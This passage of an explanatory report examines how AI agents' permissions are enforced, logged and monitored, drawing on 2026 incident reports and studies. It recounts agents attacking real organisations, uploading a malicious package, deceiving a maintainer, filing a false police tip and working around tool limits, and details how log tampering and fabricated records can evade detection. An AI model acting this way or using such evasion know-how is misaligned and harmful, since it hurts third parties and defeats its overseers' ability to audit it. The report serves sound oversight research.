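Better engineering could close gaps like these, but there are policies that no gate can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that check a program's actions one at a time and stop the program before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not on what it will do later.

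Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violations happen at a definite point and can't be undone by anything that follows. Any sequence of actions that breaks such a policy has a finite opening part, and every other sequence that begins with that part also breaks the policy.

A gate can enforce the rule "send no email after reading a file in the restricted folder" by recording only whether the agent has read such a file. It allows emails before the agent does so and blocks them afterwards. The first email after the reading would break the rule whatever the agent did next, so the gate has enough information to block it when the agent tries to send it.

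No gate can enforce the instruction "eventually summarize every lease". The agent could always summarize an unread lease later, so no delay, however long, violates the instruction. A deadline of 31 March would make failure detectable, but the gate still couldn't produce the missing summaries by refusing other actions.

Many gates can enforce only some of the policies that Schneider's result allows. The first version of Uchibeke's gate judges each call without remembering earlier ones. An agent could therefore make many payments, each within the limit, that together exceed the total its principal wanted to allow. A draft of the next version keeps running totals to prevent this.

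Rules that depend on meaning, such as Zhao's example about identifying information, pose a separate problem. Sending a tenant's name breaks that rule at a definite moment, but the gate may not detect the name.

### Permissions built into a sandbox

A sandbox enforces permission by limiting what the agent can reach. The firm might run its agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network connections. If the machine has a read-only copy of the leases and can connect only to the mail server, its settings permit the agent to read every lease and send any message the server accepts. Those settings are a coarse authorization record, even if nobody wrote the permissions down as a policy.

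The following table compares this sandbox with a gate that checks each tool call. The gate's policy forbids deletions and permits emails only to the outside lawyer.

| What the agent tries to do | Gate on tool calls | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a lease with `delete_file` | Refuses | Prevents it, because the files are read-only |
| Delete a lease using a script it may run | May miss it, because it checked only the call that started the script | Prevents it |
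| Email a lease to a stranger | Refuses | Permits it, because the mail server is reachable |
| Email the outside lawyer a tenant's bank details that the task doesn't need | Permits it | Permits it |

Uchibeke gives a similar example of an agent that tries to charge $500 when its limit is $100. A sandbox that permits connections to the payment service will let the charge through regardless of the amount, but the gate will refuse it. Uchibeke recommends using both, because a sandbox can contain harmful programs that a gate on tool calls never checks.

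Some sandboxes work more like gates. One, called ceLLMate, is for agents that use a web browser. It translates web requests into the actions they perform and blocks any action its policy doesn't allow. According to Uchibeke, it stopped all 12 simulated attacks in a test and increased response times by 7% to 15%.

A sandbox doesn't necessarily produce a decision record. If the agent tries to delete a read-only file, the operating system returns an error. Unless some software logs that error, the firm won't know that the agent tried.

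### The AI Security Institute's open connection

In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, a sandbox permitted more than its operators intended. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was giving agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It tested seven models in 122 runs and used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems.

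AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that the models' developers use to prevent misuse in cyberattacks. Both choices were common in this kind of test.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, some of which targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and deceived people in the attempt. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people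 being vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation. Such monitoring might have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

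No agent broke out of its virtual machine, and AISI says none tried to. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems as intended, but it let agents connect to everyone else's. An auditor who compared the agents' connections with the sandbox's network settings would have found nothing wrong, because the settings permitted them. The actions were unsanctioned only because AISI had not meant the test to include them. An agent that breaks through a closed boundary is a different problem, because the restriction existed but its enforcement failed.

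In *Incident Report*, a blog post about the findings, Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network sandbox. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and disabled filters. His criticism of the setup is fair, and AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models became more capable. But the setup doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in the other 112 runs had the same access and took no unsanctioned action that AISI identified.

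AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed.

A later experiment suggests that a written prohibition would have helped but would not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious case in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to resume its task. Even after they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to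 attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would more often appear in the system's or user's prompt than in a summary, so the result may not carry over exactly. They argue that test environments must prevent harm even if a model tries to leave the permitted scope.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and was able to resume most of the paused tests. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises organisations to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, and not rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

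Narrower internet access can be hard to specify. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and developers distribute many such tools through GitHub, the code-sharing site where the agent submitted its malicious code. A list of approved websites that included GitHub could have permitted both the downloads and the submission. Blocking only the submission would require a rule that lets agents download from GitHub but not post to it.

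## How actions are logged and who writes the log

A gate or a sandbox limits what the law firm's agent can do. An auditor needs an action log to learn what the agent did within those limits. Several parties can write this log, and its value as evidence depends largely on who wrote it.

### Four places to record one email

At 14:20 on 6 March, M. Ortiz approved sending the unit-7 summary to the outside lawyer in a single email. Suppose the agent sends the email 31 seconds later.

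The model may then write in the chat that it has sent the summary. The chat is often the only place where an auditor can find the agent's stated reason for an action, but the model can write the same sentence whether or not the email went out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether outsiders can check agents' records, calls this kind of text "narration" and counts it separately from other evidence.

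The harness passes the call to the mail tool and receives the result, so its log, or trace, can include the recipient, the attachment and any error message. The log can't record what happens inside a program that a call starts, and a gate on tool calls has the same limit.

Every outgoing email has to pass through the mail gateway, which can log the delivery. In Zhao's example, the gateway also computes the attachment's hash itself, so that part of its entry doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote. The gateway has no information about the agent's instructions. Zhao recommends that it also log which program sent each message, because otherwise an auditor may be unable to tell which program sent an email that matches nothing in the agent's log.

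The operating system can log each program that starts and each file that changes, and a network monitor can log connections. These records cover scripts that the harness can't track, but they show little about what the actions mean. For example, if a connection to a mail server is encrypted, the monitor can record its time and size but not the email's recipient.

The table shows what each record would contain for three different events, if all four were working properly.

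| Event | Model's account | Harness's trace | Mail gateway | Operating system and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the summary | Probably a report that it did | The call, recipient and attachment | The delivery and attachment hash | A connection to the mail server |
| A script the agent started deletes unit-7 | Perhaps nothing | The command that started the script | Nothing | The script and the deleted file |
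| The agent reports an email it never sent | A false report | The false report, with no matching call | Nothing | No connection |

Records kept in four places may not have four separate writers. For example, an auditor usually reads the model's account of its actions in the trace written by the harness, so a faulty harness can corrupt both the account and the trace.

### What a hash chain proves

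Many proposals for trustworthy logs concentrate on integrity, the property that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging format, uses a hash chain for this. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

previous(*N*) = SHA-256(entry *N* − 1 in standard form)

SHA-256 is a widely used method of computing hashes. For the law firm's agent, three entries might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

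```
     time       action                             previous
1    14:02:10   read unit-7                        none
2    14:20:31   email summary to outside counsel   5d1e...
3    14:31:05   read unit-8                        b80c...
```

The harness hashes entry 1 and copies the result, which begins 5d1e, into entry 2. It then hashes entry 2, including the copied value, and puts the result, which begins b80c, in entry 3. If an administrator later changes the recipient in entry 2, the new hash of that entry might begin 93fa, while entry 3 still contains the b80c hash. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 will find the mismatch.

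The administrator could hide the change by also correcting entry 3 and every entry after it. Signatures make this harder. The harness signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed since. The administrator can't produce a valid signature without the private key. But in Sharif's format the key belongs to the agent, so whoever controls the agent's software could rewrite the log and sign it again. Sharif therefore recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, where it would no longer match a rewritten log.

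Suppose the agent deleted unit-9 at 14:25 and the harness wrote no entry. Entry 3 still contains the correct hash of entry 2, because entry 2 was the previous entry. The signatures are valid, and the hash stored elsewhere matches. The log has integrity but is incomplete. Sharif requires an agent that has crashed to add an entry documenting the gap, but this relies on the same software that failed to record the event.

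A false entry also passes these checks if it was false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated both problems with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false records as it ran. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the log left out the model's reply and 14 in which it contained an added sentence the model had never produced.

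### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework that ran the agent. None kept one, because in every case only the framework wrote the records. Three kept a log that the framework could add to but not rewrite, and one of these included a checksum that the framework computed itself. The other thirteen had no such log.

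A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard, and its verdicts matched the first model's on fifteen of the sixteen. Human reviewers checked a sample of verdicts on other features and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of Dai and colleagues' 80% target. The sample did not include this feature. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

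One of the sixteen, SWE-agent, lost information even without interference. It accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call has an argument it rejects. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and an auditor reading one of those records would see no gap.

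These omissions conceal attempted actions but not completed ones, because SWE-agent never carried out the refused calls. If one of those calls had been a request to delete a file, an auditor looking for attempted violations would have missed it.

### What readers noticed

A careful reader might still spot a false or incomplete record. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five of the harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. Three language models and a panel of people then read the records, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

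Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When given only the final code, none of them named it more than 17% of the time.

The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and label whether they were corroborated, that is, based on something other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous, since it counts tool output that the harness copied into its own record. Even so, the models labeled their evidence as corroborated 18 to 55 percentage points more often than a mechanical check did. Between 4% and 15% of their quotations didn't appear in the material.

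To test whether readers could detect tampering, the researchers altered each of 115 records once, by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one for an event that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered versions even with the originals beside them, so the results apply to careful tampering.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
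|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged about two in five clean records as altered. Claude did best overall but missed half of the alterations. If one record in ten were altered, about half of the records Claude flagged would actually be altered, compared with fewer than one in five of those Gemini flagged.

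Omissions were especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues directly asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the incomplete records unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 faithful ones.

### A ledger outside the harness

A second writer is a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions, which the auditor can compare with the first log. Zhao argues that a claim about every action requires this second record, and proves under stated assumptions that a log written only by the agent cannot support such a claim.

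Dai and colleagues' sandbox kept a ledger that was separate from the harness's own record and that the harness couldn't write to. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, while another component logged the programs that started and the files that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record were fabrications or rewrites.

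The comparison needs exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes between it and the model. Choosing the exemptions after seeing the records could make the method look better than it is, so the researchers set every rule before the final runs.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged as containing false material |
|---|---|---|
| Records made with Claude Sonnet 5, with the unaltered originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
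| Records made with DeepSeek V4 Pro, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions; 1 with exemptions added later |
| Records made with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further harnesses, under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result for GPT-5.5 is the strongest, because nobody could have adjusted the rules to fit those records. The zero covers only the check for false material. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent had really dropped the calls reported missing. The software also flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with ledgers from the wrong runs, so the rules were not simply too loose to flag anything.

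They then gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert fabrications that would escape detection. The software caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

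A record of model traffic can also mislead, because it includes any false information the harness sends to the model. To test this, Dai and colleagues altered the output of failing tests before it reached the model or the harness's record. The proxy logged the false result, but the other component had logged each test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failing test to misreport.

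The ledger's reliability also depends on whoever runs the sandbox, because that operator could rewrite both records to make them agree. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger exactly. If the provider keeps no copies or won't release them, an auditor has to trust the operator.

One operator ran all of these tests, which were small coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the agents could reach the outside only through the proxy, so the study doesn't show how well the method would cover an agent that sends email or makes payments. The law firm would also need the gateway's record. Even in coding tasks, the ledger can't confirm the prompts that a harness writes. A change to a run's last tool output can also go unnoticed, because the harness never sends that output back to the model.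 Like any action log, the ledger contains no permissions.

### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act is the main law to require logs of this kind. Article 12, as Zhao quotes it, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Neither article lists permissions among the things to log.

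The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendment is in force as of 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that summarizes leases would probably not count as high-risk.

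Article 19 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 21 lets authorities demand access to those logs. Neither article requires logs to have a second writer, so a regulator could receive a log as one-sided as SWE-agent's.

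The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, and the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The scope published in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* covers requirements and an information model for logging events, to be used alongside a risk management system, but does not mention permissions.

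A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, does require a record of the permission decision. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe what they call an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. It has seven minimum audit fields. For the law firm's email, they might contain:

```
agent         lease-agent
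acting for    m.ortiz
resource      mail server
action        send_email; decision: allow
time and ID   6 March, 14:20:31; request 8841
risk state    device check passed
changes       no permission withdrawn
```

This is closer to a decision record than to an action log, because the gate could write it even if the email was never sent. The draft separately requires enough monitoring to reconstruct the agent's behaviour afterwards, but doesn't list the fields needed for that. Zhao also points out that the minimum fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, so the entry above would look the same if the agent had emailed the summary to a stranger.

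The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. That version is also a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Sharif's format is an individual's proposal. It requires each log entry to include the action's outcome, which may be "denied", but the fields for the authorization method and the governing policy are optional.

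Other proposals would connect authorization records and action logs more closely. One IETF draft would have each participant in a task generate its own audit records and link them to the user's intent and the permissions involved. Another IETF draft pairs a signed record of the authorized request with a record of the request the system dispatched.

### The costs of keeping more records

Storage and delay are the weakest objections to detailed logs. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per entry. An agent that writes 10,000 entries a day would produce roughly 4 to 7 gigabytes a year before compression. Those entries are small because they contain hashes instead of full inputs and outputs. Dai and colleagues' ledger keeps the content and needs at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checks. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses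 rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

Staff time is likely to cost more. Staff have to write the rules for each log format, update them when the harness changes and investigate what the comparison flags. With the exemptions chosen in advance for the DeepSeek runs, they would have had to investigate about a third of the clean records. Dai and colleagues' later results suggest that a firm can reduce that share with better rules, at least for harnesses it already knows.

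Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete record of model traffic would include every lease the agent read, including any tenants' bank details. A second log writer creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse.

Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores their hashes instead. Anyone who needs the originals keeps them in a separate system with tighter access. This protects the tenants, but an auditor who has only the log can't see who received an email. The auditor can only check whether a known set of details matches the hash. Hashing also doesn't always protect short or predictable information, since someone can hash likely values until one matches. Sharif accepts that even hashed entries may contain personal data.

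When the law requires erasure, Sharif replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that preserves the entry's place in the chain and the hash of the original. An auditor can see that an entry was there and when it was deleted, but not what it contained. A firm could use the same procedure to remove evidence of a violation and label the deletion a privacy request, so someone outside the firm may need to approve erasures.

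A second writer doesn't always need to store the content. For the law firm's email, the gateway could log the time, the recipient and the attachment's hash without storing the summary. An auditor could compare that entry with the agent's log and the approval, and would need to open the document only if the three didn't match. This check wouldn't catch an email to the right lawyer that contained a tenant's bank details, because someone would have to read it to find them.

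## Monitors and the standard they judge by

Even when a log is complete and accurate, a monitor must compare its entries with a standard to identify faults. An entry can show that the law firm's agent read unit-7 at 14:02, but not whether it should have. The choice of standard largely determines which actions the monitor flags.

### Four standards for one log

A monitor can compare the log with the written authorization record. It can also compare the log with the agent's past behaviour and flag whatever is unusual, a method called anomaly detection. Some monitors apply a general idea of harm that includes theft and leaks of private data. Others read the task and infer what the agent was meant to do.

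Suppose the firm's grant lets the agent read any lease and email the outside lawyer until 31 March. Each action in this table would be flagged by only one kind of monitor.

| Action | Standard that flags it | Why the other monitors pass it |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 April, the agent reads one more lease to finish a summary the firm still wants | Written record: the grant has expired | The reading is routine, harmless and useful for the task |
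| An agent that usually reads ten leases a day reads all 300 in one night, because the client needs the summaries early | Past behaviour: the volume is unusual | The grant covers every lease, reading them harms nobody and the task requires it |
| The agent emails the lawyer tenants' bank details, as it does every week on the firm's instructions | General idea of harm: private financial data is leaving the firm | The grant allows the email, the agent has sent similar ones before and the task calls for it |
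| Asked to summarize unit-7, the agent also reads unit-12 | Inferred scope: the task needed only unit-7 | The grant covers unit-12, the agent often reads it and reading it does no harm |

Only the reading on 1 April violated the grant, and a monitor without access to the grant couldn't have detected that. Flags based on a written record are also easy to verify, since anyone can check the date, but they repeat any mistake in the record. Anomaly detection compares an agent's actions with its history, so overstepping looks normal if the agent has done it since its first day. A monitor that looks for harm misses harmless violations, such as the deletion of Emily's worthless emails. A monitor that infers the scope can work without a written record, but it has to infer the same unstated limits as the agent and may make the same mistakes.

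### Break-ins that Anthropic had on file

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic stopped running its own cybersecurity tests two days later and began reviewing them. Before the end of the month, it found break-ins in its test records that nobody had noticed.

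Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems. The earliest was from April. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into simulated machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments.

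In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose website shared the target's name. It collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

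The remaining run involved an unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the attacks themselves.

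Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI staff had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic, by contrast, meant its test machines to be offline and told Claude in the prompts that they were, but a misunderstanding with Irregular left them connected. Any connection to the public internet therefore went against Anthropic's intent, even though the configuration allowed it, and the transcripts contained many signs of such connections.

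The prompts were a poor authorization record. A sentence like "You do not have internet access" describes the setup and does not prohibit anything, so the open connection made it false without anyone breaking a rule. None of the prompts listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Every prompt should state the permitted targets and actions and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Evaluators should also give the written scope to a monitor that follows each run and can end it.

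A reminder of the scope can lose much of its effect within a few turns. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run with a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A monitor can apply the same written scope to every action, no matter when the agent last read it.

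Before July, Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A small random sample can easily miss something this rare. If reviewers had checked a random 5% of the 141,006 runs, they would have had about a 26% chance of picking at least one of the six.

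Anthropic's first explanation, in July, also relied on Claude's own account. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because Claude's written reasoning mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims from Claude's statements alone. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI run in isolation, and they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

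The connections were the same under both explanations, so a monitor could have checked them against permitted addresses without determining what Claude believed. Anthropic found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because they treated the agent's account of its situation as true.

### The batch that the July review left out

The July review relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had agreed to examine the incidents. Those transcripts included a record of a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

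SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. It then broke into an outside organization's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out. The model never questioned whether it was authorized. In 87% of its reasoning it treated the systems as part of the exercise, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party.

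Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search made it less likely that other incidents had been missed, but the result still depended on Claude's judgement of what was serious.

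### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further actions that Anthropic considered much less severe. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, though none went through.

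The murder tip shows how long such an action can go unnoticed. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form about a real unsolved homicide, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area. The website contained no description. Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and no detective had followed it up, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

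Comparing the tip with Claude's instructions would have done little to show whether Claude was authorized to send it. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude was supposed to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

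A reviewer might reasonably call a false witness statement destructive, but a program would need a written rule to do so. A monitor looking for harm would have had a better chance of catching it, though that would depend on how severe an incident had to be for the monitor to report it. Anthropic's September search reported only incidents as severe as the break-ins, so it could have covered this run without reporting the tip. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

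### How many flags someone has to read

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor had caught all six affected runs in the July review but wrongly flagged 1% of the others:

false alarms = 1% × (141,006 − 6) = 1,410

share of flags that are real = 6 ÷ (1,410 + 6) ≈ 0.4%

A reviewer would find one affected run in every 236 flagged. At ten minutes per run, reading every flagged run would take about six working weeks. Ten minutes is optimistic, because the agents in the four incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one run in 23,500.

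People who read mostly false alarms may also begin to dismiss real ones. In a related setting, Anthropic used automated monitors to check the environments it uses to train models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and that the filter on Claude Code's autonomous mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. These results on known cases are encouraging, but a company also needs the false alarm rate on ordinary runs to judge whether staff could keep up with the flags. The live classifier blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person, so a false alarm would also stop legitimate work.

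A rule tied to a written list of allowed addresses avoids much of this problem. For a sealed test, the list can be short:

```
allow   10.20.0.0/16    the simulated network
allow   model-api       the connection to the model
deny    everything else
```

A program can check each connection against this list without judging harm, motive, or whether the internet is real. It raises a false alarm only if the list leaves out an address that the test needs. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and published its package at about action 1,400. An alert at the first outside connection would have warned staff more than a thousand actions before the package was published.

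The program needs data on where each connection ends. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, which it had permission to contact. A check on the model's own machine could therefore have shown only permitted connections, while a record from the edge of the test network would have shown the traffic leaving. If only the harness writes the log, it may not have that information.

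A list of allowed addresses is less useful when the task takes place on the open web. Anthropic's test had sent Claude to the police page, so any list that permitted the test would have included that page and could not have caught the fault, which was in what Claude typed.

### Before, during and after a run

An auditor could have found the open connection before Anthropic's tests began. During a run, a monitor could have caught the first outside connection, but the full damage was clear only afterwards. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what automated auditors can judge at these three stages. It scores 72 methods, including rule-based scanners, statistical detectors and eleven language models, on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs.

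| Evidence | Question | Data | Baseline | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Which capabilities does the agent not need? | 1,187 configurations | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
| Partial trace | Will the run fail? | 376 coding runs | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| Partial trace | Will the run fail? | 660 customer-service runs | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| Finished trace | Did the run fail? | 376 coding runs | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
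| Finished trace | Did the run fail? | 660 customer-service runs | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
| Finished trace | Which step went wrong? | 126 failed runs | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |

The configuration score is F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faults found. For predicting or detecting failure, the score is the chance that a method ranks a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The partial-trace scores are averages over four trace lengths. The last row gives the share of runs in which the method's first choice was the right step.

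Flagging every capability gives a baseline F1 of 0.601 on the configurations. The score is that high because this policy misses nothing and about 43% of the capabilities were unneeded, a share inferred from the F1 formula. The same policy would be useless on Anthropic's runs, where six in 141,006 were at fault. A scanner that combined five simple text rules scored 0.654 on the configurations, only a little above the baseline. On the configurations that both judged, a language model scored 0.695 and the scanner 0.648, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.074 for the model's lead.

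On the customer-service runs, the best method scored 0.665 even with the finished trace. This score doesn't show whether the trace lacked the necessary evidence or the methods failed to use it. Comparing scores from different stages doesn't show this either, because most of the tests use different data, labels or measures. Zhao and colleagues isolate the effect of extra evidence only by giving the same methods increasingly long portions of the same runs.

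The researchers also found shortcuts in their own data. In one of the six sources of configurations, the needed capability always came first, so a rule based only on position found all 510 unneeded ones without a mistake. Some labels depended on two language models agreeing, which guaranteed that either model would find every fault if it served as the auditor. Other labels marked a capability as unneeded because the agent hadn't used it in one recorded run, although the agent might need it in another.

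A detector can also do well by measuring little more than a run's length. Adding information about how steps depended on one another appeared to improve detection on the coding runs by 0.147 after a simple correction for size, but the change was −0.005 after a more flexible correction.

Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs, but did not treat the results as evidence. In one of the two sets, planting the faults left a mark that a trivial check detected every time. Human reviewers had also not yet confirmed that the faults in either set were realistic.

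CatchBench also does little to test whether an agent stays within its authority once a run has started. Its coding and customer-service tests measure only whether the agent failed at its task. The configuration test comes closer, but it compares an agent's capabilities with what the task needed, which may differ from what the principal was willing to allow.

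## Comparing the two records to reach an audit verdict

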